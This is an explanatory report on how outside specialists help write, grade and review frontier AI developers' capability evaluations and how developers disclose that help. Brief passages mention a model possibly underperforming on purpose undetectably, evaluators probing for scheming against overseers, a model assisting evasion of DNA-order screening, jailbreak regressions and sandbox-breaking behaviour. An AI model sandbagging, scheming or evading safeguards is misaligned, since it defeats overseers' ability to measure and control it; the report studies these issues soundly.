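# Outside expert guidance in AI developers' own capability tests: what is claimed and how it is checked

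## What is outside guidance, and where does it enter a developer's own tests?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run many of these tests. Some check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or doing AI research with hardly any human involvement. Much of this testing still happens inside the companies, as Sweta Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). But an AI company's engineers mostly don't know what makes a virus hard to grow, so the company asks people who do. Outside guidance is the advice, test material or expert judgement that such people contribute to tests the developer controls.

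Developers test before release partly because a release can be hard to take back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described common practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The Forum argues that a company that can quickly modify a deployed model can learn from limited use, but that this helps mainly with risks that grow gradually and much less with sudden, severe harm. Some abilities matter even before release, for instance if thieves could steal the model during training.

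A score has consequences only through a safety framework, the developer's published policy that ties test results to safeguards and release decisions. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Crossing a threshold doesn't by itself stop a release. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an "if-then" structure: if a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to decide whether it can safely deploy or further train the model with safeguards in place.

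Developers then publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model (also called a model card or model report). Most outsiders learn about the tests only from this report, and its contents vary. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 and found that each included useful details the others left out.

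### One test, from threat model to release

TroubleshootingBench is a set of biology questions that OpenAI built to test whether a model can spot what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The results below are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The work starts with a threat model, an account of how harm would come about and which steps stand in the way. OpenAI's biological threshold called "High" concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats. Its hypothesis is that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people pick up at the bench. The Forum's name for a test built on such a hypothesis is a bottleneck assessment. (A developer can also simply compare a new model with one it already considers safe, or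 simulate large parts of an attack with human participants, which costs far more.)

Domain experts help choose the bottleneck, and a mistake here affects every later step. The Forum concedes that a model may fail a test of the wrong bottleneck and still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Several firms now do similar modelling for cyberattacks, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Government bodies can be particularly useful at this stage. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors and their paths to harm.

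Guidance next enters when the test items are written. OpenAI had scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and microbiology write out protocols they had personally used. If a protocol came from a publication, the scientist had to change several steps significantly. Each scientist then introduced realistic errors, described the failed result, and used these to write three questions per protocol. After independent expert review, the set contained 52 protocols and 156 questions. OpenAI probably could not have done this without bench scientists, because the purpose was to use procedures that are not available online and that a model could not have memorised.

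The other three tests that OpenAI ran for the High threshold also rest on specialists' material:

- SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplied 322 virology questions.
- FutureHouse, a research organisation, had published a multiple-choice set on laboratory protocols, and OpenAI rewrote 108 of its questions to require written answers.
- Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, built 60 multiple-choice questions with OpenAI.

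To judge whether a model's score is high, the developer needs an expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same test. Twelve independent PhD experts took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold", meaning a score that suggests, without proving, that the model has the ability being tested. With twelve people, that percentile depends on roughly the third-best result, so a slightly different group could have changed the threshold considerably. The baselines for the FutureHouse and SecureBio questions come from 19 and 36 experts, respectively. The developer chooses which percentile of the participants' scores to use, and someone also has to decide how long participants get, whether they may use the internet and how to motivate them.

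Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Outsiders probably have less to add here, because the work takes deep access to the model and a lot of engineering, but they can still tell the developer what a realistic attacker would try. For some tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse requests. It describes all its results as a lower bound, since better prompting or more training might bring out more ability. A newer concern is that OpenAI found it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed on purpose and hid it, a problem that advice from virologists would not solve.

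Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but written answers like those in TroubleshootingBench are harder. In one solution described by the UK institute, domain experts write the grading rubrics, a language model applies them, and evaluators calibrate this automatic grader against scores from human experts. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper bound, which raises Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench from 48.44% to 63.46%. Both figures are above the bar for that test. On the Gryphon questions, which outside specialists helped to write, the same adjustment raises Astra's score from below the 80% bar to above it, from 63.33% to 90.00%, a difference equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions.

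Someone then has to interpret the results. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests, though OpenAI suspects that two of them have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, and said further laboratory studies with human participants might change that conclusion.

Expert opinion counted for more at the next level up, "Critical". This level concerns a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. No obvious human score marks that point. OpenAI set provisional bars for three new tests, informed by internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts, and says that setting them was difficult. On the test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the bar was 0.60 and Astra's best result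 was 0.40. OpenAI gives the bars but not the spread of the 14 opinions, so a reader can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed.

Company announcements can be even vaguer about who made the assessments. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said that internal evaluations "in addition to expert assessments" had led it to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Those experts could be OpenAI employees.

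The developer decides whether to release a model. Outsiders' evidence can influence that decision and the safeguards that go with it, but advising on a test gives them no authority over either. According to the Forum, designated people inside the company have the authority to approve or block a release, and they formally accept any remaining risk. OpenAI kept its High safeguards for biology. It also concluded that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and planned, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, to open advanced cyber work only to a group of testers at first.

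OpenAI said in September that it was considering retiring TroubleshootingBench, but the test is still in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from the end of October. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has separate headings for evaluations "used to assess" a threshold and for "additional informational assessments", which helps readers work out how much a given outside contribution mattered.

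### Who the outsiders are

Biosecurity specialists know which laboratory steps beginners fail at and which published knowledge is dangerous. Cyber specialists can judge whether a model's attacks would work against real defences; one such firm, Irregular, tested Astra. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, develop tests and run them on developers' models. Consultancies such as Gryphon Scientific do commissioned work, including writing test questions. Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for their governments.

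Biotechnology firms and university laboratories also contribute, often by supplying data without giving an opinion. Velocity Bio, for example, gave OpenAI unpublished measurements of 411 mutations of a human protein.

### Two ways of sorting the work

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) has the most detailed scheme for classifying what outside experts do. It gives third-party assessments three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

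Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, and it comes in three kinds:

- Replication testing means running the developer's tests again. It is the most direct check, but the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and details down to the exact prompts, and models don't give the same answer every time.
- In a methodology review, the assessor examines how the developer tests without rerunning anything. Do questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon, say, or only a general knowledge of microbiology? Such a review can find a badly designed test but will miss errors that only show up when the test runs.
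- A holistic review follows the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe, looking for unstated assumptions and selective use of data. Since reviewers work from documents, they see what the developer intended, which may differ from what it built.

Robustness means testing the developer's safety claims by other methods. In open-ended assessment, outsiders choose their own tests, as in the Forum's examples of METR and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming against its overseers. In adversarial testing, outsiders try to break the model's safeguards as an attacker would. Agreement between groups that used different methods is better evidence than one group's result, but few people have both the testing skills and the domain knowledge. Before February 2025, the UK institute wrote that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify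 a system as safe.

Supplementation means adding to the developer's own capacity. Outsiders bring domain expertise (a biologist helps design a test) or methodological diversity (a safety engineer brings techniques from another industry). The Forum says the purpose is typically not to examine the developer's work.

OpenAI, a Forum member, published a different list three months later in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The first item is independent evaluation, in which outside teams apply their own methods to an early version of a model. The second is methodology review, which OpenAI used for its open-weight model gpt-oss. The third is probing by subject-matter experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, then scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.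 OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which it defines as stress-testing specific safeguards.

The two lists overlap only in part:

| Forum's function and subtype | Nearest of OpenAI's three forms |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmation: replication testing | None |
| Confirmation: methodology review | Methodology review |
| Confirmation: holistic review | Partly methodology review, which also covers how OpenAI interprets risk |
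| Robustness: open-ended assessment | Independent evaluation |
| Robustness: adversarial testing | None; OpenAI lists red teaming separately |
| Supplementation: domain expertise | Partly expert probing |
| Supplementation: methodological diversity | None |

The gap in the domain expertise row matters most here. The scientists who wrote TroubleshootingBench supplied expertise for a test that OpenAI designed and ran. That is supplementation in the Forum's sense, but it isn't an independent evaluation, a methodology review or expert probing. OpenAI's list therefore has no term for some of the most substantial outside help in its biology tests.

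The Forum's terms also need careful reading, because it says sufficiently independent staff inside a company may carry out an open-ended assessment, even though its subject is third parties. It also promised a follow-up report that would map its terms to existing testing standards. The Forum's list of *Publications*, with entries up to the end of July 2026, shows no such report.

An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's tests. Item writing, expert baselines, advice on thresholds and expert probing all count as outside guidance because the developer controls the test they contribute to. A methodology review is also guidance if the developer decides what to do with the recommendations, even when the review serves as a check too. An independent evaluation is a test that the outside evaluator designs and runs with its own methods.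 An audit is a third category, in which non-public information is used to check against a stated standard.

One organisation can do several of these things for the same model. OpenAI's own virology test used questions from SecureBio, and Astra scored 55.78% on it, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio also tested a pre-release version of Astra on its Virology Capabilities Test and reported a score of 57.8%, leaving out the questions the model refused. OpenAI published all three figures in the Astra card, but only the 57.8% comes from an independent evaluation.

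## What do developers say about the outside help they receive?

Developers describe outside help in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework contains promises that a company makes before it knows how capable its next model will be, and these tend to leave the important decisions with the company. The claims in system cards, which cover finished models, are more specific, though some are so short that a reader can't tell who did the work.

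### Promises made in advance

A promise about outside help is useful to the public only if people could find out that the company had broken it. If a company promises that an outside evaluator will test every model before release, releasing one without that test would break the promise, and someone would probably notice. But a company that promises only to seek outside input "as appropriate" decides what is appropriate, so it can release a model without any outside input and still keep its promise.

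Loose wording of this kind is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI developers manage risk. They found that most of the companies leave themselves discretion over major steps, including a halt to development, with wording like "may consider" or "as appropriate". They also found it unclear who would make the final decision. These findings cover the frameworks as a whole, so they don't show exactly how loose each company's promises about outside experts are.

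Developers have decent reasons for some of the vagueness. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the technical questions are so uncertain, and a company writing in 2025 could hardly have known which outside groups would be able to test its models in late 2026. A less admirable reason is that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which now makes a precise promise legally riskier than a vague one.

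A company may also do more than its framework commits it to, and OpenAI probably does. According to Kumari, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, describes automated tests alongside deeper assessments involving experts and external researchers. That description doesn't establish when OpenAI has to involve them.

OpenAI was much more concrete about what it had already done. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a standard questionnaire for AI developers. Asked whether it uses independent outside expertise to assess risks, OpenAI answered "Yes" and referred to an earlier answer, which listed work with the US and UK government institutes, METR and Apollo Research. That answer also listed more than 100 outside red teamers for its older model GPT-4o, who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to several snapshots of the model for several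 months. But OpenAI commits to reporting outsiders' findings in system cards only "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, so a reader who sees no outside findings in a card can't tell whether there were any to report.

The same imbalance runs through the terms that OpenAI described in November 2025. The outsiders' obligations are firm: they sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI's own obligations are mostly conditional. It gives deeper access "when the evaluations necessitate it", and it considers methodology review suitable "in certain contexts". (One of its promises is firm, namely that payment never depends on the results.)

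Anthropic made a more checkable promise in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anyone can see whether those results appear. The same announcement says that Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and that it is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, though these discussions commit nobody to anything. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That wording allows a signatory to use only one of the two, although auditing a company is a different job from testing its model.

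OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would work inside the company. They would assess the model's alignment, its safeguards and OpenAI's monitoring systems. This gives outsiders substantial access, but the plan includes no commitment about who will help with the next biology or cyber capability test.

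Developers also change their commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since the previous report. These include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and revisions to how Anthropic redacts its Risk Reports and who reviews them. So if an outsider agrees that a model is below a threshold, readers need to know which version of the threshold the outsider meant. Stelling and colleagues make a related complaint about the industry, that it's hard to tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

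### Claims about recent models

The best information about a particular model often comes from outsiders. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and two weeks later SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gave dates, versions and results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own descriptions of some of the newer biology tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cybersecurity, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives further figures.

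In September, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and another *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) mentions their outside testers.

In the table, "not stated" means not stated in the text where the claim appears. For Anthropic's two September models, that text is the executive summary; for the academics, it is OpenAI's description of the test; for the UK institute, it is the abstract of its report; and for Mythos 5.2, it is the press article.

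| Model | Outsider | What it did | Version and access | When | Finding | Change that followed | Own account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Ran its own biology tests | Versions with full, partial and no biological safeguards | 26 October to 13 November | No step change in ability; one version rarely refused a dangerous task | OpenAI supplied a version that always refused it | Yes, 2 December |
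| GPT-6.2 Astra | Seven academics, unnamed | Supplied 21 unpublished results | Not stated | Experiments date from 2025 or 2026 | None; OpenAI ran the test | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Ran a simulated attack on a company network | Cyber safeguards off | Not stated | Model succeeded in all 12 attempts | Not stated | Yes, 1 December |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | UK AISI, Frontier Design, METR | Tested the model | Underlying model | Before release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
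| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not stated | "External testing" of AI research ability | Not stated | Before release | "Consistent with" Anthropic's view | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | "External testing" of AI research ability | Not stated | Before release | "Consistent with" Anthropic's view | Not stated | Not stated |

The column on changes has the most gaps and is probably the most important, because a change to the model shows that a finding reached someone who could act on it. SecureBio's case is the only one in the table that readers can follow from start to finish. It received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request. The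 first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which SecureBio considered only a partial protection because a user could apply the same advice to a harmful sequence.

OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all the requests with the filters off. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been blocked either way. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter, because attackers may get around the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

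OpenAI's own highlights for the release may refer to this episode. According to the highlights, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI doesn't say who observed the regressions, so a reader can't tell from this sentence whether an outsider was involved. The sentence may well concern a different problem, since SecureBio's finding was about missing refusals and OpenAI's sentence is about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

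SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, after having the updated launch candidates for a week. That was enough time to rerun a set of benchmarks, but probably not enough for much new investigation. The UK institute's account became public on 1 December and SecureBio's on 2 December, so anyone who judged the model on launch day had to rely on OpenAI's description.

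Outsiders may also test a different version of the model from the one the company sells. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, another post by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR tested an early version which "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". This mismatch is fairly harmless, because if the stronger version falls short of a threshold, the weaker one should too. If the early version had been the weaker one, a reader could have learned little about the released model from the same result.

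A related difficulty arises when a developer sells one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two share the same underlying model and that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A test of the underlying model therefore measures the abilities of both, but not whether Fable's safeguards work. The UK institute likewise says that its own cyber results, obtained with the safeguards disabled, don't describe the public product.

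Cards also differ in how much space they give outsiders. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the UK institute and Apollo Research separate, named sections on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the contents list, Apollo's section and the next chapter both start on page 43, so Apollo's section is less than a page long. In that next chapter, which covers whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, OpenAI's own results run for about 27 pages and the UK institute's part for about one. A short section doesn't prove that the testing was shallow, since the outsider may publish a longer report, but Apollo's is too short to show readers what Apollo did.

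Companies also edit these documents after release. OpenAI revised the same card on 9, 22 and 29 September, and one revision corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes at the top of the card, a practice that Stelling and colleagues found missing from safety frameworks. Anyone who quotes a card should give the version's date.

### What the wording supports

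The wording developers use can change how much outside involvement a reader infers. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, as "an internal, exploratory OpenAI evaluation". In the same passage, which Turner quotes, OpenAI writes, "We collected 21 private experimental results from seven academics". Because the results were unpublished, the model probably hadn't seen the answers before, which is valuable. But the sentence gives no reason to think that the academics approved of the test, saw the scores or agreed with OpenAI's interpretation. "Developed with experts" would be a natural summary, but it would suggest that the academics did more than supply data.

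For the older GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes: "We also ran robustness evaluations in collaboration with Gray Swan". Gray Swan builds tools for attacking AI systems to find weaknesses. "We" means that OpenAI took part in running the tests, but "in collaboration with" could mean that Gray Swan designed the attacks, provided the software or worked beside OpenAI's staff. Similarly, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the outside firm Irregular, states that the firm "worked with OpenAI" to evaluate the model on three sets of cyber challenges. It reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures make the claim more useful, however the work was divided, because another group could in principle compare its own result with them.

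"Reviewed" describes a different activity. OpenAI wrote about gpt-oss that "external assessors reviewed the methods and evidence". This was a methodology review, so the assessors didn't repeat the tests. If they were competent and had no serious remaining objections, their review is some evidence that the method was reasonable. Readers also need to know whether the assessors were satisfied at the end, because "reviewed" could also describe a report they criticized harshly.

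A developer may use the word "review" even when the reviewer is not an outsider. In the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", the reviewer is Anthropic's own model.

"Tested by" is the strongest of these phrases, at least when the sentence names the tester. On 1 September, Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, "External testing by AI safety researchers at METR produced findings consistent with this assessment". Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in the executive summary for Opus 5.5, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination". Because the first sentence names METR, a reader can go there to look for a report and ask questions. A reader who stops at the Opus 5.5 summary learns only that someone outside the company tested something.

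Both sentences also depend on "consistent with", which is a weak claim. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 remained far from replacing its researchers, and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI. A finding can be consistent with that view and also fit a much more worrying one. For example, if a tester estimated a speed-up of between 1.2 and 3 times, that range would be equally consistent with less than a doubling and more than one.

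A similar case arose in November. The blogger thezvi reports that METR estimated AI research inside Anthropic had sped up by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. A few days later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for AI research. The blogger objects that Anthropic couldn't be confident of this after METR's report. The post notes that METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, though the two are reasonably close in ability. The best estimate of 1.9 is also below 2, if METR and Anthropic measure the same thing. But because the upper figure is 3, "consistent with" would seem accurate here while leaving out what a reader most needs to know. The summary should give the outsider's estimate and its range.

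Some claims combine the work of insiders and outsiders. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that internal and third-party experts had assessed the limits of the model's cyber abilities. Expert-led work showed that Astra could use unknown flaws to run its own code in a security-hardened browser. OpenAI concluded from such results and benchmark scores that the model had reached Critical. The announcement is clearer than the August statement about unspecified "expert assessments", but it doesn't separate the employees' findings from the outsiders'. Likewise, OpenAI supports its claim that Astra resists jailbreaks by citing "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". Readers can conclude from that phrase only that at least one outsider took part.

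Outside sources may be named inconsistently even within a single launch. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 discovered had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. The same article quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, on how well the model finds flaws in Firefox. Both are claims about usefulness rather than safety assessments. A reader could ask Mozilla whether it agrees with the quotation, but has no way to check the other claim with the firm because it is unnamed.

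### Why developers say little

The reason developers give most readily for withholding details is that they could help attackers. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would be useful to malicious actors. This is plainly true of some material. During its cyber tests, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown ways to escape a protective layer in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Publishing the methods before a fix exists would put Chrome's users at risk. By contrast, SecureBio's refusal rates showed the public that a safeguard had failed while giving an attacker almost nothing to use.

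Test items can also leak, and a later model may then memorise them in training. OpenAI said it added two new cyber tests for Astra because of the possible effect of exposure to old software flaws. For one of them, it used only flaws from the preceding three months. The other, SRE-Bench, asks a model to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Its authors wrote the software from scratch and kept the code private. Astra completed 88.0% of the SRE-Bench tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Bio-Probe's results are unpublished, which also guards against memorisation.

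Because the questions are secret, readers can't judge whether they are any good. Developers could help by publishing a few retired examples or by naming a specialist who has seen the whole set and is willing to comment on it. Neither step would expose the remaining questions.

Developers also want to protect their business. Anthropic considers computing power and training information commercially sensitive, among other things, and OpenAI wants outsiders to publish without compromising its confidential information or intellectual property. OpenAI also says it reviews their drafts to catch factual errors. That is a fair reason to read a draft before publication, but a weaker reason to require its approval, since the company could publish a correction.

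METR spent about 11 weeks on internal data and interviews for its report on how fast Anthropic is progressing, and Anthropic redacted parts of the result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, explained why in a November statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

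The roadmap argument is plausible but awkward, because much of the information that would help a competitor is also what the public would need to judge the estimate. The argument also suits Anthropic commercially, so an outsider can't easily tell which motive was behind a given redaction. Anthropic's answer to this general problem is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluator more and the company somewhat less, which is probably an improvement as long as the evaluator is allowed to say how much the company removed and whether the missing parts affect the conclusion.

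None of these reasons explains most of the gaps in the table. An attacker or a competitor would gain little from learning which organisation tested Opus 5.5, in which week, on which version, and whether Anthropic changed anything afterwards. Anthropic had named METR in the equivalent sentence three weeks earlier. Individual scientists may have good reason to stay anonymous, especially if they know how to handle dangerous pathogens, but a developer could still state their fields, how many there were and what it asked them to do.

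## How do outside specialists help to write the tests and judge the answers?

Some developers use outside specialists only for a set of questions or little more, while others involve them in almost every stage of a test. Both approaches appear in the biology tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ran on their leading models in spring 2025. Anthropic had the consultancy Deloitte write questions, mark answers and try to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) that outsiders had already made. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* lists three parts of a public benchmark from FutureHouse, an early version of SecureBio's virology questions, and a public set of chemistry and biology questions meant as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Google DeepMind could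 have used the public ones without speaking to the people who wrote them.

### From the threat model to the marked answer

For its o3 model, OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific to design long-form questions and detailed marking rubrics. It chose the firm for its experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the questions cover five stages, from an attacker's first idea to the release of an agent. The partnership also produced a set of multiple-choice questions about things that textbooks leave out. For some of these, an outsider would have to know people in the field or track down whoever wrote the relevant papers. Only someone who has tried the procedure would know the answers to the others.

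For the older model o1, Gryphon found virologists and molecular biologists who described problems they had solved during their careers, and OpenAI turned their accounts into 50 open-ended questions. If a scientist never sees the finished question, a small change in wording could make the expected answer wrong without anyone noticing.

These troubleshooting questions are useful only if hands-on knowledge is an obstacle for an attacker, and specialists don't fully agree that it is. In its May 2025 card for Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that the experts it surveyed generally considered such knowledge important, but that some thought its importance as a barrier was overstated. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments, though informed by experts, rest on hard-to-test assumptions about the path to a weapon. More troubleshooting questions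 from specialists wouldn't settle the disagreement, because they would all assume that hands-on knowledge is an obstacle.

A developer may not see the tests for nuclear and radiological weapons at all. Anthropic ran no tests of its own in these areas and relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level metrics and guidance to protect sensitive information. This arrangement is closer to an independent evaluation than to expert guidance on a developer's own tests. Anthropic could act on the advice but could hardly check the questions behind it.

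OpenAI graded o3's answers to long-form questions automatically, using a version of o1-preview without its safeguards. A biosecurity expert checked the results, and OpenAI adjusted the rubric and the grader in response. This would correct mistakes the expert noticed, but a check by one expert can't show how often two experts would mark the same answer differently, and an automatic grader can't be much more reliable than the experts it imitates.

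Deloitte's staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic had people mark the answers. Opus 4 did better than human experts on 17 questions, compared with 18 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic called the scoring unreliable because people had done the marking, so the one-question drop isn't meaningful. The unreliability probably doesn't affect Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 was below the threshold, because the threshold was 27.

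Deloitte's marking mattered more in an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the risk would be acceptable if this ratio was 2.8 or less. If Deloitte had given the internet-only group an average of 22.5% and the other group the same marks, the ratio would have reached 2.8. Anthropic considered the result too close to that limit to rule out the danger, and released Opus 4 with stronger protections.

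Deloitte had also updated its rubric since Anthropic tested the previous model, so Anthropic reported what that model's uplift would be under the new rubric (1.53 times). Without this figure, readers might have attributed a difference caused by the new rubric to the new model.

The AI company Faculty.ai stayed involved longer than most suppliers. It helped Anthropic develop six tasks in computational biology, and outside partners helped set upper and lower thresholds for them. Faculty's specialists then read the model's work with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic found that Claude could sometimes get a very high score by looking up or remembering published results, although the tasks were meant to test its analysis of something new. This problem is hard to spot from a score alone, which is a good reason to let the people who wrote a test see how the model passed it.

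Deloitte contributed to even more of the evidence on Opus 4, since it also helped to build longer virology tasks and its staff questioned the model. Using one firm several times makes sense when few firms have the expertise. But if Deloitte's specialists were wrong about what holds attackers back, the same error could affect four pieces of evidence that look separate.

Most of the 2025 suppliers still appear in cards from autumn 2026:

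| Supplier | Contribution to the spring 2025 tests | Named for biology tests in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SecureBio | Virology questions for all three developers; further tests for Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| FutureHouse | Public benchmark of laboratory skills, which all three used | OpenAI, but not Anthropic for Mythos 5.1 |
| Gryphon Scientific | Questions and rubrics with OpenAI | OpenAI |
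| Deloitte | Questions, marking and expert probing for Anthropic | Anthropic, for the longer virology tasks |
| Signature Science | Longer virology tasks for Anthropic | Anthropic, for the same tasks |
| Faculty.ai | Computational biology tasks for Anthropic | Not Anthropic for Mythos 5.1 |

Some of the outside groups are new. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, and Frontier Design Group on its tests of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's November card, as Turner quotes it, includes an exploratory test from Sequitur Research that measures how much simulated laboratory work a model can do on its own.

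A developer may also keep reporting results from an outside supplier's test after losing confidence in it. In September, Anthropic still reported results from SecureBio's test on DNA screening but said it planned to drop the test. Anthropic doubts that a high score means the model's designs would work biologically, and it found that the automatic scoring can reject valid approaches and pass useless ones.

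### Where the human score comes from

The human score on the multiple-choice questions that OpenAI created with Gryphon depends heavily on which summary statistic a developer chooses. The o1 card gives the median expert's score, 57%, and the o3 card gives the 80th percentile, 63%. Both cards also give a "consensus" score of 80%, apparently what the experts' pooled answers would earn.

These figures help to interpret GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score of 63.33% on a Gryphon set. The supplier, the format and the 80% bar suggest that this is the same set. If so, Astra beat the median expert, roughly matched the 80th percentile and fell far short of the consensus, which OpenAI uses as its bar. In a test for dangerous ability, a bar as high as 80% is lenient, because a model can do very well before it counts as a concern.

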